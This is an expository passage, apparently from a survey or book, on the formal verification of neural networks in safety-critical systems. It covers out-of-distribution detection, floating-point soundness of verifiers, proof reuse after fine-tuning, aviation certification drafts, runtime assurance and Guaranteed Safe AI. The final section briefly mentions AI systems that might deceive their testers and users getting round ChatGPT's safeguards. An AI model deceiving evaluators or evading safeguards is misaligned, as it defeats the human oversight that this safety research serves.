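A system could instead use out-of-distribution detection to recognize unfamiliar inputs and refuse to classify them. A reliable detector would remove much of the need to describe unseen data, because the proof could cover familiar images and a fallback could handle the rest.

The task is difficult because the detector has to learn from familiar pictures alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when an algorithm can approach the best possible detector as its training data grow, whatever the unfamiliar data are. They prove that no algorithm can do so in general. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the same picture can belong to either group. Even without overlap, detectors based on standard fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital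 pictures technically meet this condition, but this is of little practical help because the number of possible pictures has more than four million digits. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm" and that different situations need different detectors.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extend the negative result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. If the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection can be impossible to learn even when the amount of training data isn't limited in advance. Any finite collection of pictures is consistent with many boundaries between the two groups. For example, a thousand daylight pictures could come from a world where dusk is familiar but rare, or from one where it is unfamiliar.

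Detecting unfamiliar inputs is provably learnable under stronger assumptions. One such assumption is that every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than a fixed distance. A detector that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it rarely rejects a familiar one. Another sufficient assumption is that the two groups don't overlap and that the probability density of one of them changes smoothly.

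The number of examples can be a serious obstacle. On MNIST, with a fixed distance of 0.3 per pixel, a detector that compared each test picture with the other 9,999 would reject all 10,000. With a larger distance it would reject fewer, but the guarantee would then require unfamiliar pictures to differ more from familiar ones.

Practical detectors of unfamiliar pictures often measure distance between features that a trained network computes from the pictures, while others use the network's uncertainty. Garov and Chaudhuri note that such methods do reasonably well on benchmarks, possibly because the unfamiliar pictures there are clearly different from the training pictures. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that both approaches measure something other than unfamiliarity. A blurred figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist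 makes a network uncertain even if the training data contained many like it. A network may also confidently label an animal absent from its training data as a dog, because it has learned only the features that separate its known labels. Li, Lu and colleagues find that larger models and more data don't remove these errors, and that detectors based on generative models also have limits.

An engineer can measure a detector's success rate only on unfamiliar pictures that someone has thought to collect. A detector that flags 99% of pictures taken in snow and fog may still miss most pictures of a flooded road.

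## Rounding and retraining: when the running network is not the proved one

A verifier analyses a network as a formula made of its weights and the arithmetic that combines them, but the chip that runs the network in a car rounds the result of almost every calculation. Developers may also retrain the network after the proof is finished. In both cases the theorem still holds for the network it describes, but the car does not run exactly that network.

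### Why the order of addition matters

Neural networks typically compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Around 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of its steps:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

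A neuron may add up hundreds of products. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explain in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the order of these additions depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once. When many processors share the work, the order can vary from run to run, so rounding may make the same network return slightly different outputs for the same picture.

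Rounding can also break a property of a single function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its value never falls as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. The computer rounds up when it adds 1 to the larger x, which makes the denominator too large and lowers the result.

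### Sound for the formula or for the chip

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network could produce. Many verifiers control the rounding in their own calculations, but this helps establish only theoretical soundness.

The sum above illustrates the difference. A careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If it computes 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 first, nothing needs rounding and it gets exactly 1. That is correct in exact arithmetic but wrong for a chip that adds the 1 first and gets 0. If the verifier follows the chip's order, it places 100,000,001 between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, and the final result between 0 and 8, a range that contains both answers.

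Szász and colleagues tested well-known verifiers of several types and found that none was practically sound. They prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the deployed network always uses one known order of operations, precision and rounding rule, and the verifier follows them exactly. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is intractable in general. The proof therefore assumes a particular chip and software library.

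*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed how to efficiently find cases in which rounding made two verifiers give wrong results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) still lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and CORA among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. These three tools produced several of the proofs in earlier sections.

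An engineer could instead verify the network's program code, including its rounding, with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 examples, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the examples and an incorrect one on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

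### A certifier with its own proof

Verifiers are programs, so they can contain bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a verifier written, for this reason, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that proves code meets its specification.

Their program, called a certifier, checks local robustness with a short calculation. For each pair of labels, it computes a sensitivity L, an upper bound on how much one label's lead over the other can change per unit of distance between pictures. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose the winning label leads by 2.5, L is 6, and the certificate should cover all pictures within a distance ε = 0.3 of the original. The lead can fall by at most 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, so the label cannot change.

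The certifier finds L once per network by bounding how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs and multiplying these bounds. Checking an output then takes about 8 milliseconds.

Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in an earlier, unverified program that used the same test. One bug made it underestimate L for networks with very small weights. On a network that triggered this bug, the program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test pictures were correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. The team found label-changing alterations within that distance for 8,682 of the pictures the program had certified. Another bug made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal, even though the slightest change can then decide the label. The third flaw was that, with extremely small weights, rounding made the computed L zero, so the program certified everything.

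The Dafny proof rules out such errors in the new certifier by showing that whenever the program certifies a picture, every picture within distance ε of it receives the same label. The program calculates with exact fractions and keeps track of any digits it drops. The proof takes a few standard mathematical facts as axioms and applies only to fully connected ReLU networks without biases (the constants that layers usually add to their sums). These safeguards reduce precision only slightly. On the MNIST digits, the new certifier certified 95.74% of test pictures at a distance of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program.

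Tobler and colleagues have proved that their certifier's code meets its specification, but that specification describes a network that computes in exact arithmetic. The proof therefore does not cover rounding in the network being certified.

### Including the network's rounding

Murray later investigated whether this gap matters. In a search of three normally trained networks, Murray found no certified test picture whose label changed within the usual distance when the network ran in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding produced false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. The risk is greater if an attacker controls the weights. In specially altered networks with almost normal accuracy, Murray found false certificates for 24 of 9,549 certified MNIST pictures and 7.9% of certified pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

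Raising L can't solve the problem, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two pictures are. Murray therefore keeps L for the ideal network and subtracts two allowances for rounding, one for the picture itself and one for any picture within distance ε. In the example above, the lead of 2.5 could fall by 1.8 to 0.7. If rounding can change the lead by at most 0.1 in each of the two runs, at least 0.5 remains, so the certificate is valid for the running network.

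The table gives the share of test pictures certified for 32-bit networks. For the last column, Murray tightened the allowances by also running each network in 64-bit arithmetic.

| Pictures | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

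The method loses the most certificates on CIFAR-10 because the allowances grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 pictures are large relative to the small changes that the certificates cover. At 16 bits, the method certifies nothing, which is a serious limitation because specialised hardware often uses 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

Murray worked with AI assistants to prove the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, and audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. The Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof. The theory also leaves out some shortcuts that real chips use, such as fusing several operations into one.

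### When a proof survives retraining

Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, also changes a network's outputs, and a similar calculation shows when a proof still applies afterwards. Suppose a verifier has proved that the score for "brake" exceeds the score for "continue" by at least 0.30 for every permitted input. If fine-tuning changes no output by more than 0.1, "brake" can lose 0.1 and "continue" can gain 0.1, which leaves a lead of at least 0.10, so the property still holds. If outputs can change by up to 0.2, the lead could fall to −0.10. The property may still hold in that case, but it needs a new proof.

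The limit of 0.1 needs its own proof, because it must hold for untested inputs. Researchers have built tools that bound the difference between two networks, such as a network and its compressed version, over a whole set of inputs. Another option is to reuse intermediate results from the old proof.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the old proof's bounds for each layer to verify a fine-tuned network. The old proof gives each layer a set that contains every output the layer can produce from the previous set, starting with the set of permitted inputs. The last layer's set contains only safe outputs. After fine-tuning, the verifier checks whether each new layer still maps the previous old set into its own old set. If every layer passes, the new network is safe.

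Each of these checks involves only one layer, so they can run in parallel. If the check fails at one layer, the verifier enlarges the set after that layer and recalculates forwards, layer by layer, until a result fits inside an old set again. In the worst case this never happens, and the verifier has to redo the whole proof.

Cheng and Yan tested proof reuse on a one-tenth-scale model car that used a camera to follow a track. They split the network into two parts and checked them in parallel. For four fine-tuned versions, the slower check took 4.19% to 37.52% as long as the original proof. But the proofs left out the layers that process the image, whose weights the team kept fixed during fine-tuning. The results therefore show that reuse can work for the last part of a vision network, but they don't cover the whole path from the camera to the steering.

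### Reusing the search

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that saves a complete verifier's search on the original network as a tree and starts from that tree when verifying the modified network. The tree branches wherever the verifier split a neuron into "on" and "off" cases, and each end point is a case the verifier settled.

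In a small worked example, the original proof needed nine rounds of bounding. Four were inconclusive and led to splits, and the other five settled the end points. For the updated network, IVAN can go straight to those five end points, which together cover every input. It also measures how much each split improved the bounds and removes the splits that helped little. In the example, this leaves three end points, and the verifier settles all of them without further splitting.

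IVAN checks every end point on the new network, so the result is a complete proof or a counterexample, however much the weights have changed. A large change only makes the old tree less useful, because the verifier has to split more cases.

The team tested IVAN mainly on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory. The mean speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a factor of 43. Coarser rounding changes the weights more and reduces the benefit. For one MNIST network, the speed-up was 4.4 times with 16-bit weights but only 2.0 times with 8-bit. Easy proofs became slightly slower because IVAN had to store the tree.

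If only the last layer changes, Ugare and colleagues can calculate in advance how far its weights may move before the old tree might fail. Suppose the proved lead between two outputs is 0.30 and the values entering the last layer have a combined size of at most 10. The weights may then move by up to 0.30/(√2 × 10), or about 0.021, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If many weights change together, each can therefore move only a little.

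A user who receives a fine-tuned model may not be allowed to see its weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes proofs that a released model differs from a trusted one only in permitted ways, without revealing the weights. A policy might limit the total size of the change or the number of weights that differ. These proofs don't establish how the model behaves. A limit on the size of the change could guarantee behaviour if combined with a proof of how far the trusted model's chosen output leads the alternatives, but nobody has such a proof for large language models.

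### The same network in new surroundings

A network can also stay fixed while its inputs change. Cheng and Yan's proof covered the range of values they had recorded on the track, plus a buffer. As the car kept driving, a monitor reported images that produced values outside this range. The team enlarged the range to include them and then had to show that the property still held over the larger range.

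In one example, a small network has two inputs that originally lay between −1 and 1, and the old proof relied on a certain neuron never exceeding 12. When the inputs may rise to 1.1, interval bounds put the neuron's maximum at 12.4, so the old proof seems to fail. But an exact calculation for the first two layers gives a true maximum of 6.2. The original bound was loose enough to cover the new inputs, so the rest of the old proof still applies.

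A sensitivity limit can give the same result without examining the layers. If the old outputs lay between 1 and 8, the sensitivity is at most 100, and every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, then the new outputs differ from the old ones by at most 2 and stay between −1 and 10. That is acceptable if every output from −10 to 10 is safe. In the experiment with the model car, extending the proof to the new inputs took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the time needed for the original proof.

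These extensions cover new inputs only after the car has encountered them. They also leave the set of safe outputs unchanged, even though an obstacle on the track could make a previously safe steering target dangerous. Cheng and Yan's method can show that the network still meets its specification, but someone has to check separately whether the specification is out of date.

A change of sensor can be harder to detect, because its readings may stay within the proved range. Suppose a network provably brakes for every reading below 30 metres. If a replacement sensor reads 5 metres too high, an obstacle at 29 metres produces a reading of 34, and the network may not brake. The open-loop proof is still correct, but the closed-loop proof no longer applies because it relies on accurate readings. Worn brakes would undermine it too.

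Engineers may also want to ask a new question about the same network, such as whether a property holds for a narrower range of speeds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how a verifier can reuse the combinations of neuron states it has already ruled out. If no input in the old range can switch two particular neurons on together, no input in a smaller range can either, so the verifier can skip that case. It can't safely skip the case if the range grows, because the combination may become possible.

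### Systems that keep learning

For a system that learns while it runs, even a fast new proof may come too late. At IVAN's average speed-up for image classifiers, a proof that took 100 seconds still takes about 42, and a robot may adjust its weights many times in that time.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) do the proof before the updates. They calculate a region around the current weights in which every network keeps a required level of performance. Training can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as the weights stay in the region. If the region limits a weight to between 0.9 and 1.1 and training would move it to 1.3, the method sets it to 1.1.

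To find the region, they use interval bounds like those in the first section, but let the weights vary instead of the inputs. An optimisation program widens the range of each weight as far as it can while the bounds still show adequate performance on stored examples. If the network later learns another task, they calculate a region for that task too and keep further updates where the regions overlap. In a test where a network learned the ten MNIST digits two at a time, the method performed about as well as established ways of preventing forgetting, which give no guarantee.

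The interval bounds become looser in deeper networks, so the early layers may be able to change very little. A region that contains only the current weights would also satisfy the definition, but the network could then learn nothing. The network is also not guaranteed to do well on its new task.

The guarantee also covers only average performance on the old data distribution. It does not show that a property holds for every input, and a system often keeps learning because conditions have changed.

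Some of the proofs in earlier sections avoid the problem because they do not depend on the weights. For example, a car's planner can keep learning as long as a separate program enforces the rules for safe following distances. This doesn't help if the component that keeps learning is the one that perceives the road. Aviation standards are stricter and so far accept only models with frozen weights.

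According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidelines that permit planned updates to a model in a medical device if the manufacturer can demonstrate in advance that they are safe. The agency calls the plan for these updates a predetermined change control plan. A certified region of weights could form part of the evidence, but it guarantees only average accuracy. If the required accuracy is 95%, an updated model could meet it while being wrong about every patient in a group that makes up 4% of the data, provided it was right about almost everyone else.

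For a network like the one that doses vancomycin, a plan could require every new version to satisfy the same inequality as the original before being used on patients. Only that check would have to run again, because the Rocq proof holds for any network that passes it.

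## Aviation standards: fixing the boundary and the operating conditions on paper

A regulator has to decide whether an aircraft with a learned component may fly, even if nobody can prove that the component is correct. To make this decision manageable, aviation authorities and manufacturers are drafting rules under which the applicant defines a boundary around the model, declares its operating conditions and freezes its weights. The evidence then has to cover only that version of the component in those conditions, and it will probably be mostly tests and records rather than proofs.

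### Why the existing software rules do not fit

Developers of aircraft software follow the DO-178C standard. They begin with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and each item of software, and then write the code. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. If the crew must get a warning when less than 500 kg of fuel remains, a reviewer can find the line that compares the fuel reading with 500. The reviewer can also trace from the code to the requirements and find any line that serves none.

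A requirement to detect other aircraft in a camera image doesn't correspond to any particular weight in a neural network. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) that training breaks the link between the requirements and the network. The designer cannot derive detailed requirements that describe the network, or show that they cover the higher-level requirements. The network takes the place of the detailed requirements.

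A reviewer can still check that the program in the aircraft carries out the network's arithmetic correctly. This would catch a programming error, but not a network that mistakes a shadow for an aircraft. Safety engineers also normally list the ways each part can fail, but the FAA warns that a learned component's abnormal behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable".

### A boundary around the model

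SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. The committee planned to publish its draft standard, named both ARP6983 and ED-324, in June 2026 but missed that date. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

The committee outlined the seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025, in a presentation titled *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, so the final text may differ.

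The draft's central concept is the machine learning constituent, a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat this set as a single unit when they collect evidence. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of this processing. Before the model runs, software may clean the data, rescale them or compute features from them. Afterwards, it may convert the outputs back into ordinary units or blend the outputs of several models.

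The aircraft collision-avoidance networks show why this processing belongs inside the boundary. One of their collisions probably came from the jump between −180 and +180 degrees in the direction to the intruder. An assessment of the network alone could easily miss this fault, because both values are valid inputs. If the constituent includes the step that turns a direction into a number, the assessment has to cover that step as well as the network.

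Conventional rules still apply outside the boundary and supply the requirements the constituent must meet. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". For example, the constituent might have to detect an aircraft in at least 99% of test images. Nobody then has to define an aircraft in pixels but, as with the pedestrian detectors, such a threshold doesn't limit how long an error lasts.

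The first edition of the new standard covers only models whose weights stay fixed in service and that were trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. Applicants also may not use it for any function above development assurance level C, which corresponds to a "major" failure. Aviation's levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Applicants would therefore have no agreed standard for a learned component whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

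### Regulators in Europe and the United States

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They would apply the EU AI Act's requirements to aviation, and they cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. The consultation closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

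EASA's guidance goes further than the proposed rules. Its June draft (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", which may run with nobody present to supervise. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". It also suggests that regulators ask applicants what the system should not be used for.

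The FAA has relied less on new rules. Its existing regulations require equipment to perform its intended function without creating unacceptable hazards, and the FAA expects them to be adequate for frozen models. There is no accepted way to show compliance, however, so the agency agrees on the evidence with each applicant in project-specific "issue papers". To gain experience at low risk, it suggests starting with functions whose failure would be minor, one level below the limit in the draft standard.

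In 2024 the FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical frozen models within three to five years. It expected systems that keep learning in service to remain a research topic for more than three years. Its research questions include whether a designer can adequately describe the environment where a system will operate. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, although the work behind it ended in September 2024.

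### A takeoff in two numbers

An operational design domain states the conditions in which a system or component must work. Kaakai and colleagues, whose approach feeds into the draft standard, distinguish the conditions for the whole aircraft from the part engineers assign to each component. The description lists parameters, each with a range. Some parameters describe the surroundings, such as air temperature, or brightness and blur for a camera. Others describe the aircraft's state, such as altitude, or whether the component must keep working after a sensor fails.

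In one example, a learned component supports takeoff. Its operating conditions are altitude and Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The aircraft must work across the full range of altitudes and Mach numbers in a flight, but the component needs to work in only a small part of that range.

| Domain | Mach number | Altitude (ft) | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
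| Constituent, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 | It handles only the takeoff |
| Model inside it | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 | Developers have too few data on takeoffs below sea level |
| Constituent, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 | Heavy cargo aircraft may take off faster than the specification allows |

At an airfield 1,000 feet below sea level, the constituent must work but the model must not receive the data. The constituent therefore needs an altitude check and another way to handle the takeoff. The check is easy to write because altitude is measured. The higher speeds of cargo aircraft are a greater concern, since designers who forgot about these aircraft might discover the missing requirement only in service.

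Separate ranges also allow combinations that never occur. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet would mean an aircraft standing on a runway at that altitude, and Kaakai and colleagues say no such runway exists. They cut this corner off the domain, which leaves an irregular pentagon instead of a rectangle.

A description can also state how often conditions occur, and combinations matter here too. Suppose half of all flights take place at night and a tenth in freezing weather. The share of flights on freezing nights could then be anywhere from zero to a tenth. A test set could match both figures and contain no freezing nights at all. Only the joint distribution, which gives the frequency of each combination, would reveal the gap.

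### Counting what the data cover

Under EASA's guidance, the test data should cover the whole operational design domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". A complete data set contains every relevant combination of conditions, and a representative one contains them in roughly the proportions that occur in service. But the guidance doesn't settle how an applicant should demonstrate completeness.

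Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method and try it on VerticalCAS, the simplified system that orders climbs and descents. They divide each parameter into intervals, or bins:

- 100 bins of 30 feet for the altitude difference between the two aircraft
- 32 bins for each aircraft's vertical speed
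- 60 bins of one second for the time until the aircraft are closest
- 9 bins for the previous advisory

Multiplying these gives 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues assume that the other aircraft flies level and ignore the previous advisory, which leaves 192,000.

They then remove combinations that they consider incapable of leading to a near collision. With ten seconds left, an aircraft that climbs or descends at up to 3,200 feet per minute can close at most 533 feet. Adding the 100-foot limit for a near collision gives 633 feet, so they exclude larger altitude differences. They also exclude encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416 combinations, and the data set is complete once it contains at least one example of each.

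The team's existing collection of 1.97 million data points covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6%, which is unsurprising because the collection had a different purpose. The list of 74,415 empty combinations is useful because engineers can turn them into new simulations.

Stefani and colleagues stress that coverage is necessary but not sufficient, because testing one example in a bin doesn't show that the model behaves correctly there. They also say their reductions discard no safety-relevant combination, which seems too strong. Aircraft that are moving apart are safe only if the system doesn't then order a manoeuvre that brings them back together. The ACAS Xu prototype made this kind of mistake in the tail chase.

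Ignoring the previous advisory is also risky. If a system has a separate network for each previous advisory, like the one Teuber and colleagues analysed, a single example could mark a combination as covered even if most of the networks had never run on it.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten parameters with ten bins each give ten billion. Stefani and colleagues suggest merging related parameters and, if the regulator agrees, leaving out very unlikely combinations. To identify those combinations, engineers would have to estimate the parameters' joint distribution from data, which may contain few examples of rare conditions.

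### A feature nobody listed

The takeoff domain includes altitude and Mach number but not air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft flying at the same speed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of an aircraft at 14,000 feet that would normally be at Mach 0.3 but is at Mach 0.225 in warmer air. The model then gives the response for Mach 0.225, which is wrong for the situation. The problem is real, but the effect is smaller than in this example, since air 30 °C warmer than usual would lower Mach 0.3 only to about 0.28.

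The input passes every check because both its values lie within the stated ranges. Temperature isn't on the list because the designers didn't know to watch it. The coverage count doesn't reveal the problem either, since data from cool days have already filled the bin. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data and warn that a monitor may be unable to detect them.

Sometimes the model's output falls outside a plausible range and reveals the problem. Otherwise, Kaakai and colleagues rely on a thorough search for relevant parameters during development, and on data from tests and service to find any that the search missed. The designers can then add temperature to the description. With ten temperature bins, the number of combinations could grow tenfold, and the old data would count towards covering them only if someone had recorded the temperature.

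The FAA would handle departures from the original operating conditions through its existing programme for monitoring the safety of aircraft in service, which is also how aviation deals with unexpected problems in conventional equipment. This monitoring can stop a problem from recurring, but it does not protect the first flight that encounters it.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance protects a system without proving anything about the learned controller. A monitor watches the system while it runs and hands control to a simpler, verified controller, the fallback, before the situation becomes dangerous. This requires two proofs:

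1. **The fallback is safe.** There is a set of recoverable states from which the fallback can always prevent an accident.
2. **The switch comes in time.** Whenever the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, the system will still be in a recoverable state when the fallback could next take over, whatever the learned controller does until then.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays safe no matter how badly the network performs. The argument resembles the one for control envelopes in the aircraft section, but it doesn't require a proof that the network always chooses a permitted action.

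Suppose a learned controller sets the speed of a taxiing aircraft that must stop before a line. The aircraft is moving at 10 m/s and can accelerate at up to 1 m/s². The fallback decelerates it at 2 m/s² or more. The monitor runs a check every half second, and the brakes take another half second to respond.

In the worst case, the aircraft keeps accelerating for a full second after a check. It travels 10.5 metres and reaches 11 m/s, then needs 11²/(2 × 2), or about 30 metres, to stop. The monitor must therefore switch unless the line is at least 41 metres away. If the designer allowed only for the braking distance at the current speed, 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres, the aircraft could stop almost 16 metres beyond the line.

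These proofs still need an environment model. On an icy surface where the brakes achieve only 1 m/s², the safe distance grows to 71 metres. A monitor that switches at 41 metres would then be too late, even though both proofs are correct for a dry surface.

The fallback must also leave the aircraft somewhere safe. Stopping may be safe on a quiet taxiway but not on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. In flight, an aircraft cannot stop at all. The ACAS Xu networks cannot use the original table of scores as a fallback because it doesn't fit on the hardware.

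The FAA lists runtime assurance as a research topic and asks why the backup should not be the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. In the taxiing example, the backup cannot replace the learned controller because it only brakes and would never get the aircraft to the runway. A more useful backup would make the learned controller harder to justify. The FAA also asks whether designers have built the monitor's model correctly and how confident anyone can be in the backup's guarantee.

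### Whether a fallback can replace a proof of the network

Runtime assurance works for a network of any size, even one too large for any verifier. The guarantee still holds after retraining, as long as the monitor, the fallback and the aircraft stay the same. Engineers can write the monitor and the fallback as ordinary software that traces to requirements under DO-178C. If a regulator accepts that these two parts alone ensure safety, an applicant might be able to use a learned controller in a more critical function than the draft standard would otherwise allow.

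One drawback of a cautious monitor is that it will often take over when the network would have done nothing wrong. On a long enough run, the TaxiNet monitor was almost certain to interrupt the aircraft. Designers may respond by making the monitor less sensitive or slower to act, much as Uber did with the braking delay in its test car.

The taxiing monitor needs the aircraft's speed and its distance from the line, which wheel sensors, satellite navigation and a map could provide without any learned component. For controllers like the taxiing one, runtime assurance seems better than trying to prove the network correct, provided that a safe fallback exists.

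But if the aircraft must also stop for a truck on the taxiway, the monitor must detect the truck. If it relies on a camera and a neural network, the guarantee holds only if the network detects every truck in time, which is the requirement nobody could prove in the first place. If the learned controller uses the same network, a single missed truck can make both fail, because the controller keeps going and the monitor does not intervene. A detector of unfamiliar images could trigger the switch, but it would be another learned component with no general guarantee.

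The monitor has an easier task than the controller because it only needs to establish whether anything solid lies within 41 metres, not distinguish a truck from a bus. Radar or lidar may be able to do this without a trained model. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent or dissimilar inputs to catch errors in data that look normal. Engineers would still need separate evidence of how the second sensor performs in rain, in snow and on objects that reflect its signal poorly. They would also have to show that the conditions that blind the camera don't blind the second sensor too.

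## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs relative to a model of the world

The draft aviation standard confines a learned component to one task under stated conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for proofs for AI systems with much broader abilities, including systems that might deceive the people testing them. Its 17 authors include Seshia, Wing and Barrett, whose work earlier sections describe. The paper argues that testing alone can't rule out serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

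### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system needs three things besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model and produces a certificate, such as a formal proof, that others can check.

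Guaranteed safe AI uses the usual arrangement of a system, an environment and a property, but the environment is much larger. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification.

In the formal definition of guaranteed safe AI, a world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes. The specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions), such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds this value, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range, such as above 0.999.

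The verifier can check each of the AI's outputs and block any that lacks a valid proof, so it doesn't have to analyse the AI's weights. Steve Omohundro, one of the 17 authors, calls such a checker a gatekeeper in a comment on co-author Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

A gatekeeper is practical because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Factoring 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct, even if they don't trust whoever suggested it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people need to understand only those lines, not the proof. But they also need to understand what the proof assumes about the world, which is much harder.

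### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully. The last column gives rough parallels from the earlier cases.

| Level | World model | Rough parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the design | Crash rates from road tests |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Generated runway images |
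| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against known scientific models | None |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The equations for vancomycin |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | None |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Robustness certificates |

A higher level doesn't make a proof more useful. A robustness certificate holds in every possible world because it concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so it can't show that a car will stop. Auditing a model doesn't make it accurate either. Any pharmacologist can read the vancomycin equations, but the equations still underestimate the drug's concentration just after an infusion.

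At level 4, the model over-approximates the real physics. For example, a model of water in a pipe could ignore individual molecules if it allowed every flow they can produce. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the "immense computational complexity" of building and verifying such models to be one of the main obstacles.

One proposal for surroundings too complex to model by hand is to learn the model from data. Learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations, so the method would keep many candidate theories and weight each by how well it fits the evidence. This helps if one of the candidates is roughly right, but reweighting can't add an important feature, such as snow, that all of them leave out.

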